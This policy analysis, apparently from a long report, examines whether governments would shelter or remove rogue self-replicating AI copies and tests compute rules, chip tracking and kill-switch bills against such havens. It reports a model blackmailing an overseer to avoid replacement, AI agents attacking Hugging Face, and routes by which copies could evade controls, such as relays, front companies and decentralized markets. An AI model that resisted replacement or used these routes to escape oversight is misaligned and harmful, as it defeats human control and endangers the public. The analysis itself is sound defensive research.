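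Finally, a host government might distrust the state asking for removal, since a request to search a data center could be cover for espionage. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value safety talks partly for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who read that would have reason to be wary of the next request. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, Trump had called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Chinese leaders had dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their language, but a warning about a rogue AI could easily revive the suspicion.

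### What a host would risk

The copy might act against the government that shelters it. A commentary from LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, describes simulations in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 learned that a person was about to replace it with an AI that had different goals, and tried to blackmail that person 96% of the time. Claude Opus 4 is an older model and had reason to think that ethical alternatives would fail, so the figure is a poor predictor of what a copy would do to a government. But the simulations do show that a model can treat the person in charge of it as an obstacle.

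The online post *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI* suggests that a rogue AI might bribe or blackmail governments. A bribe could also lead to blackmail, since the AI could threaten to expose the official who accepted it.

A host government would also have less leverage over an AI than over a gang. Evil Corp's leaders had homes and relatives in Moscow, but an AI has no family to threaten and can't be jailed. The host could switch off the chips on its territory, which would be a serious threat if they ran eight of the AI's ten copies but a minor one if they ran one of a hundred.

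It is also unclear which copies a bargain would bind. One copy might agree to spare local hospitals, and a successor with altered instructions might then attack them. Deals between officials and hackers break down too, but the same people often deal with each other for years and can punish a betrayal. However, a host government could often read the copy's notes and instructions on the machine, which would give it a better view of the copy's plans than most patrons have of a gang's.

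Other states might respond with force. The United States and some of its allies claim a right to attack armed groups in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop them, and the United States used this argument to justify its strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Many lawyers and governments reject the doctrine, and it is unclear whether it would cover an AI copy. Russia's nuclear weapons would deter such an attack, so the threat matters mainly to weaker host countries.

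Most of these risks come from letting the copy run outside the government's control, and the government could get most of the benefits by taking the files and stopping the copy. So a well-informed government would usually have little reason to shelter a running copy. But governments are often badly informed, and the officials who decide may have interests of their own.

### Three forms of shelter

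In deliberate protection, the government knows about the copy and shields it. The closest precedent is the cybercrime group Evil Corp, whose leaders had a well-connected protector. Foreign investigators would probably meet flat denials and be refused access, and the copy's traffic might move to a state-owned network. The government could change its mind if the copy caused harm at home, if there was evidence that the copy had disobeyed it, or if it saw a chance for a diplomatic trade. Russia, for example, arrested members of the ransomware group REvil when it seemed to expect something from Washington in return.

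A government that looks away has heard about the copy but does nothing. Russia has treated most of its ransomware groups this way, and Cambodia did the same with scam compounds for years. The host country's police might lose a request, ask for more evidence or announce an investigation that never ends. Pressure from a state the host depends on can get it to act, as China's probably did against the compounds. A rogue AI would probably also attract more foreign attention than an ordinary gang, making it riskier for the host to look away.

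The third possibility is that the government does not know the copy is there. The precedent is a botnet such as Conficker, which ran on computers in most countries without any government's approval, rather than a gang that a government protects. Even OpenAI took weeks to notice what its own agents were doing. Outsiders would see no reaction until someone told the government about the copy, and then probably a fairly quick shutdown. An internet address, a time and some technical evidence could be enough to make the government act.

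A government can move from one form to another. Once it ignores a credible report, it is looking away. Officials in the same government can also be in different positions. For example, a local officer might take money for a server that the foreign ministry truthfully denies knowing about.

### Why denials are hard to judge

A copy's visible address may belong to a relay while the copy runs on chips in another country. Palisade's chain of copies crossed three borders in under three hours, so the machine that investigators trace may be idle by the time its government receives their request. Someone could also rent servers in a country to make its government look guilty. Network traffic rarely shows whether an AI or a person is behind an attack.

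A government falsely accused of sheltering a rogue AI would struggle to prove its innocence, because no search can rule out a hidden copy, and a government that is sheltering one can exploit this difficulty by issuing the same denial.

A government's reaction to evidence is more informative than its first statement. Suppose investigators trace a copy to a server in another country. They start with the probabilities in the first column below, then send the government the server's address and their evidence. The middle columns are assumptions about how often each kind of host would still do nothing, and the remaining values follow from Bayes' rule.

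| Form of shelter | Starting probability | Chance of no action after a week | Chance of no action after a month | Probability after a week's inaction | Probability after a month's inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate protection | 5% | 95% | 95% | 7% | 15% |
| Looking away | 25% | 90% | 80% | 32% | 63% |
| Not knowing at first | 70% | 60% | 10% | 61% | 22% |

In this example, a week of silence is only weak evidence against the host government, because slow paperwork could explain it. After a month, the government is unlikely to be innocently unaware, but it is still much more likely to be ignoring the AI than deliberately protecting it. Accusing the government of using the AI as a weapon would require other evidence, such as instructions or payments. Waiting for a clearer answer is also risky, since a copy that doubles every three days would have about a thousand descendants after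 a month.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on an exercise in which RAND put groups of Americans through a simulated crisis of this kind. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth run, so most participants in the first three were analysts.

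Each run lasted two hours. The participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. In the first turn, they learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks had occurred worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown motives had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories.

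The response that participants favored depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Essential partner |

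Participants considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilize against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. But they identified steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any crisis, for discussing a rogue AI.

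If the United States mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese weapon, it might threaten China, the government whose help it needed most. China would then have good reason to keep foreign investigators out even if it were not harboring a copy, and its refusal would look like guilt.

The agreement among four groups is decent evidence that attribution would be an early and difficult question in a real crisis. It is weaker evidence that attribution would matter most, because the scenario did not identify the culprit and the facilitator asked about it. The groups also received a confirmed answer after one week, in the second turn, while real investigators might need longer and still disagree.

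Role-play is good at exposing missing plans and conflicts between options, because people have to choose. It can't show how often a government would choose a given option. Participants had no voters or allies to answer to and no careers at risk, and they had only two hours. Smith and colleagues present their results as an initial view of the issues and plan further runs.

More importantly, all the players were advising an American president, and nobody played a foreign government suspected of sheltering the agents. In the scenario, the agents had spread worldwide, including through American systems, so there was no single haven to negotiate over. We can therefore learn a lot from the exercise about how Washington might treat a suspected host, but almost nothing about whether that host would give up the copy. A better test would have former Chinese, Russian or Cambodian officials play the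 host government and give them a private reason to keep the copy.

### Whether the major powers share an interest in removal

The optimistic argument is that no government benefits from an AI that nobody controls. China and Russia treat uncontrolled information as a threat to domestic stability, so they should dislike an uncontrolled AI at least as much as Western governments do. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay, raises the possibility that the United States and China could cooperate to keep powerful AI systems from other states and private groups.

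Official statements support a modest version of this. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed.

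After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced another US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.) Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried a matching Chinese announcement. During the visit, Xi said the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", in a translation that ChinaTechNews quotes.

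Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at their November meeting in Shenzhen, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

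None of these statements commits either government to removing a copy from its territory, and the agreement on military decisions concerns systems that armed forces operate. The incident channel is the most relevant part, but two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at a Beijing university, has warned of the same danger. All these arrangements involve only two countries and exclude Russia.

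A shared interest in the outcome may not be enough to make a host act, because the host bears the costs of removal while everyone enjoys the benefits. A government that weighed only its own interests would remove a copy if

*s × D + P > V + C*

where *D* is the damage the copy would do worldwide, *s* is the share that falls on the host, *P* is the value of the rewards gained and penalties avoided by acting, *V* is what the copy is worth to the host, and *C* is the cost of removal, including any secrets that investigators might learn.

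Suppose a copy would do $100 million of damage, 2% of it in the host country. The host would lose $2 million if it did nothing. If *V* and *C* add up to $5 million, other states would have to supply more than $3 million in pressure or rewards to make acting worthwhile. If the copy would instead do $10 billion of damage, the host's own loss at the same 2% share would be $200 million, and it should act without being asked. The optimistic argument therefore works for an AI that everyone recognizes as a catastrophe, but much less well for one that mostly steals from people in other countries.

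Leaders' beliefs about *D* also matter, because a leader who expects to be able to shut an AI down easily later will see less need for an awkward shutdown now. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that "we always have something to stop them", but points out that strong AI systems run across many machines and have no single plug.

### States that refuse inspection

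Barnett worries that major powers would find intrusive inspections unacceptable, especially at military sites and secret AI programs. The concern is mainly about verifying a ban on training dangerous models, but it also applies to rogue copies, because a government could move a copy to a site closed to foreigners.

Barnett offers some grounds for hope, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. Barnett also considers a refusal of inspection reversible, unlike the release of an autonomous model. However, START inspectors could count missiles and launchers, which are much harder to hide or duplicate than a model's weights.

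A government could also refuse foreign inspection but shut the server down itself and announce that it had done so. If the copy had been attacking other countries and the attacks stopped, those countries would have some evidence of the shutdown. If the copy had drawn little attention, they would have only the government's word.

### Which parts of the analogy hold

The comparison with cybercriminals holds best for individual officials and hosting firms. They could take money from an AI copy as readily as from a hacker, perhaps without knowing that an AI was paying. Governments that tolerate crime against foreigners tend to act when the victims are their own citizens or when a powerful neighbor insists, and they would probably act against a rogue AI in the same cases.

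The analogy with cybercriminals is much weaker for deliberate protection by a national government. Russia could use Evil Corp because its members feared the state and had skills the state couldn't simply duplicate. Neither condition clearly holds for an AI. A government is therefore more likely to shelter a rogue AI by ignoring it or not knowing about it, at least until a copy does enough damage to get the government's full attention.

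A government that did take notice would be more likely to seize a valuable model than to leave it running freely. It could shut down the rogue copy, which other countries would welcome, and keep the weights for itself.

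## Rules and emergency plans, tested against the havens

Most of the government rules that might deny a rogue AI its computers were designed for other purposes, such as catching hackers or keeping chips out of China. Few of these rules were in force in early December 2026, and nearly all of them depend on a seller, developer or network operator obeying the law.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

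In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government make cloud providers check who their customers are, as banks do (*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). Providers would verify customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim point out that a provider can suspend access to rented chips at any time, while a government has little control over a chip after its sale. But they wanted the threshold to apply only to companies training frontier models, and a copy running on two or even sixteen chips would fall far below it.

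The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule in January 2024 that would also cover small customers. It would require American companies that rent out computing to verify their foreign customers' identities. According to Blank Rome's *US Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing Know Your Customer*, their foreign resellers would have to do the same, and the department could bar customers from particular countries. Providers would also have to report foreigners who trained large models that could help with hacking.

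Nearly three years later, the department seems to have neither completed the rule nor formally withdrawn it. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. The identity checks rest on a January 2021 executive order, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security says directed it to propose them. The reports on AI training rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In March 2026, the department withdrew a different draft rule on worldwide permits for chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

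A completed rule would hinder resellers like MaxiDed's merchants, because foreign merchants reselling American servers would have to verify their customers. But a dishonest merchant could invent the records, and an AI copy posing as an American customer might avoid the check.

The checks would also have to work at nearly every seller. If each of 20 sellers independently caught 90% of false identities, a copy that tried them all would still have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting in somewhere. Sellers could improve on this by sharing data about the customers they rejected, but that would include honest people rejected by mistake.

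### Remote access to chips

American export rules restrict who can buy advanced chips, but a foreign customer can often rent the same chips over the internet. Senator McCormick's office (2025) quotes a complaint that the Bureau of Industry and Security has no authority to require a license for such rentals.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology if that use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The government would then have to write the restrictions.

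According to a summary on CongressDocket, the bill defines remote access as use of equipment over a network by a "foreign person" in a different location. An AI copy is not a legal person, so a seller would have to judge whether the customer was foreign by who appeared to be behind the account. A copy that rented through an American shell company might not look foreign. IAPS, an AI policy institute, also considers the Senate version's definition of cloud services too narrow in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*.

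### Chip location

The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not ended up in a forbidden country. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examined the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspections and location checks by "ping". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection and that the rules might not apply until a year after the act becomes law.

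In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so

*greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2*

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometers away and can't be in China. A cheater can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster, so a smuggled chip would either not reply or reply too late to pass the check. This works only if nobody has extracted the chip's key and put it in another machine.

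The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster supports the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing.

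Both kinds of control may soon become law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. His approval was the last one needed. The package includes the Chip Security Act and language against Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. Congress had not released the final text by the next day, so it could still change.

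Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is. If a copy rents an H100 in Ohio, the chip stays in Ohio and passes the check. The checks would help mainly by making it harder for hosts in permissive jurisdictions to buy smuggled chips, and they would not cover chips already abroad. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, chips installed before the rules applied would still make up about 40% of it a year later. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold.

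### The 2025 guidance on bulletproof hosting

On 19 November 2025, the day of the Media Land sanctions, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Bulletproof Defense*, a guide to dealing with bulletproof hosts. The agencies advise companies and internet providers to keep lists of the addresses and networks that these hosts use, filter traffic to and from them, and share what they learn. They also want internet providers to verify new customers and agree on common standards of conduct, which would make it harder for a bulletproof host to find an upstream provider.

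The guidance is voluntary. A network that follows it protects its own users, but the copy keeps running. The copy can also reach filtered networks through a relay at an ordinary hosting company, as Media Land's customers did. It would be much more effective for every upstream provider to disconnect the server, because the server then couldn't reach a relay.

Blocking too broadly would cut off honest customers, so the agencies recommend filtering carefully, down to single IP addresses if necessary. But a host can evade these narrow filters by giving its customers new addresses.

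### Laws aimed at AI itself

No American bill introduced in 2026 seems to address self-replicating AI by name. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the risks of general-purpose AI, and since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. In California, a law in force since January 2026 counts a model's evasion of its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk and requires developers to report serious incidents. Both laws regulate developers but give them no power over a copy on someone else's server.

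The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) comes closest among American bills to dealing with rogue copies. Its definition of loss of control includes a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The company would have to obey the order even while appealing it.

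The bill would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing. At November 2026 prices, $100 million buys about 34 million hours on an H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million hours on a similar chip to train its V3 model in 2024. The bill would therefore not cover most models small enough to copy cheaply, or a bulletproof host that runs somebody else's model.

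The bill also might not cover the incident that prompted it, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. It would apply only to incidents that occur outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, during which a population of copies that doubled every three days would grow 32-fold.

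The bill would be more useful against an agent that rents its model, since the department could order the AI company to suspend the agent's account. But the agent could move to a smaller company that the bill doesn't cover. In late November the bill was still in committee.

Other bills focus on development. The 2025 Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems for risks including loss of control. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Such laws might prevent some escapes, but they wouldn't remove a copy that already existed.

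In the UK Parliament, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a cybersecurity bill would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system inside it, in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that supporters intend it for catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security. The bill had reached committee in the House of Lords by late August 2026. A minister could use such a power within hours against a copy running in a British data center, but not against one in Russia.

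### The controls side by side

The ratings below are judgments about what each control would do if governments adopted it and carried it out well.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 | Bulletproof host | Permissive jurisdiction | Decentralized compute market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US identity checks | Proposed in 2024, not completed | Partial: harder to resell American servers | Weak: local sellers can ignore them | Weak: unclear who must check |
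| US limits on remote access | The House passed one version; related language is due to join the defense bill | Weak: a host can rent through a front company | Weak: no control over local owners | Weak: a wallet shows no nationality |
| US chip location checks | Due to join the defense bill | Partial: fewer smuggled chips | Partial: fewer smuggled chips | Weak: the chips need not move |
| Joint hosting guidance | Published, voluntary | Partial: suppliers may refuse service | Weak: local networks can ignore it | Weak: addresses belong to many ordinary owners |
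| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Weak, except against agents that rent large companies' models | Same | Same |
| UK shutdown power | Proposed amendment | Strong inside Britain only | None | Partial: British data centers only |

A copy would be hardest to reach if its host, chips and internet connection were all in a permissive jurisdiction. Suppose a company in Russia already owns a few H100s, connects through a Russian network and accepts cryptocurrency. It doesn't use an American provider that must check its customers, and its chips entered the country before any location rule took effect. Foreign networks could filter its traffic and sanctions could make replacement chips expensive, but neither would switch the machines off.

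No employee approves each rental in a decentralized market, so it is hard to decide who must obey the rules. A government could require every hardware owner to check customers. That might be realistic for the few dozen commercial owners on Akash in 2026, but much less so for thousands of people with gaming cards at home. It could also make the developers add checks to their software by threatening prosecutions like those over Tornado Cash.

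A rule about what chips run, rather than where they are, would fill much of this gap. Barnett discusses systems for verifying that chips run only approved, safe models. Such a system would catch a copy on any monitored chip, no matter who rented it. But it would have to cover even small clusters, and no bill in the table proposes this.

### Objections to the controls

**Privacy.** Identity checks create records of who rents which server, and a hacker or a government could use them to find a dissident's website. Egan and Heim would limit this risk by checking only customers who rent enormous amounts of computing power. That protects nearly everyone's privacy but exempts an AI copy running on two chips. A threshold low enough to catch the copy would also cover many small businesses and researchers.

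Location checks raise a similar concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the tracking features could give attackers a way into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that ping checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. This reply is convincing for a check that reveals only a rough distance, but it doesn't rule out flaws in the software that performs the check.

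**Cost to small providers.** Slack, Duffy and colleagues, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, call the Commerce rule potentially burdensome and note that its definition of rented computing covers services such as proxies and content delivery. The rule would let each provider tailor its program, which should reduce the burden somewhat.

The relative cost of a check also depends on what the customer rents. A $2 check would be 40% of the first month's rent for a $5-a-month server, but less than 0.1% for two H100s. Requiring checks only for customers who rent AI chips would therefore be cheap, and it would still cover copies that run their own weights. It would miss an agent that runs on a $5 server and pays an AI company for access to a model, so the AI company would have to check that customer.

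**Displacement to unregulated sellers.** Strict rules in one country could send customers to sellers in another. Egan and Heim propose persuading other governments to adopt similar checks. Supporters of chip tracking argue that verifying chips' locations would let the United States export more of them safely, so fewer buyers would turn to Chinese alternatives.

While suitable chips remain scarce, displacement should matter less for AI chips than for ordinary servers, because a copy that lawful sellers turned away would have to wait longer for a machine.

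### Preparing for a loss of control

Emergency planners have paid more attention to developers than to havens. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend shared definitions and detection criteria, regular exercises, better tracking of computing resources, and rapid, flexible containment measures. They also encourage governments to consider making incident reports mandatory.

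Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A haven makes late detection more likely, because its operator has little interest in looking. Their main recommendations concern governments, AI developers and researchers. A plan for a copy in a haven would also need to include hosting firms and upstream providers, because they can disconnect the copy.

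In February 2026, IST proposed a warning system based on a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. It has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. Warning levels run from 0 to 5. Level 0 means no indicators have been observed, Level 1 covers behavior seen only in research, and Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread.

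The indicator most relevant to havens is unauthorized acquisition of resources, which includes moving data out to establish a lasting presence. But a single copy at a bulletproof host would be hard to place on the scale, because it would be an isolated incident, as at Level 2, yet its developer's controls would already have failed completely, as at Level 5. The levels are more useful for tracking a trend across many systems than for deciding how to respond to one. A clearer trigger for an emergency plan would be credible evidence that a model is running where nobody with the authority to stop it can do so.

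Someone also has to notice the indicators. Developers can watch their own models, but evidence about a copy in a haven would mostly come from its victims, whose complaints might never mention AI. Governments could ask organizations like Spamhaus to pass on complaints that show signs of an AI agent, such as attacks that adapt quickly to each target.

### The extreme options

The RAND paper whose remedies Barnett doubted is Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025). Vermeer examined three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and found none of them reliable.

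The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear weapon produces when it explodes far above the ground. The pulse can damage electronics within line of sight of the explosion. From 400 kilometers up, it would reach everything within a radius of about 2,200 kilometers, an area covering 3% of the Earth's surface. Reaching copies on several continents would therefore take many explosions, which would also damage power grids and hospitals and might start a nuclear war.

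Shutting down the internet would isolate the copies but leave their processors running, so a copy that had paid a month's rent in advance could wait out a week-long shutdown. A shutdown would also be hard to carry out, because the internet consists of more than 70,000 separately run networks with no common off switch, and the people hunting the copies would need the internet themselves.

AI countermeasures are programs that would hunt rogue copies or compete with them for computing power. To reach a copy in a haven, such a program would have to break into other people's machines. It would then pose some of the same dangers as the copy, including the risk that its makers could not recall it.

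Vermeer's scenario is close to the worst case. A few copies in known havens leave many other options.

### Between a complaint and a last resort

| Step | Who can take it | How a copy might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Close the account or stop the server | The host, or a court with authority over it | The host refuses |
| Disconnect the host | Its upstream providers | The host has another connection |
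| Refuse traffic from its addresses | Each network, for its own users | The copy uses relays |
| Freeze tokens or close AI accounts | The companies that issue or run them | The copy uses other tokens or an open-weight model |
| Seize the server | Local police | Another copy is running elsewhere |
| Hack the server and stop the copy | An intelligence agency or, in some countries, police | The host restores it from a backup |
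| Cut communications or power to an area | A government or company that controls the lines | The site has generators and satellite links |

An emergency team could take these steps at the same time. It could ask upstream providers to disconnect a host while AI companies closed the copy's accounts and police prepared a search. Acting together would give the copy less warning and less time to move.

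Disconnecting a host can take honest customers offline, cutting off an area can affect hospitals and emergency calls, and hacking a server in another country may breach that country's sovereignty. Somebody would have to decide in advance how much evidence justifies each step, because a company could profit greatly from false evidence that a rogue AI was running at a competitor's data center.

No body seems to have general authority to order these steps across borders. The UN Security Council comes closest, because Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it require member states to interrupt communications with a country, completely or in part. But any of its five permanent members, including Russia and China, can veto a decision, and a state that ignored the order would still control its own servers. The cybercrime conventions only let states ask each other for help.

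The organizations that manage the internet's shared directories have declined to play this role. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN, which coordinates domain names, to revoke Russia's national domains. It also asked RIPE NCC, the address registry for Europe, to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their addresses. Both refused, arguing that they had to stay neutral. They might be more willing to act against a rogue AI, but neither organization could switch off a server.

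An American shutdown authority that reached abroad would also meet resistance. In July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to a Reuters report cited in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Foreign governments were already worried about Washington's control over the AI models they use.

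Private companies can act across borders with less formality, as McColo's upstream providers did when they disconnected it. Large network operators could agree in advance on whom to call, what evidence they need and who pays if they disconnect the wrong customer. Even if a Russian operator did not join, the others could stop carrying traffic for the host it protects.
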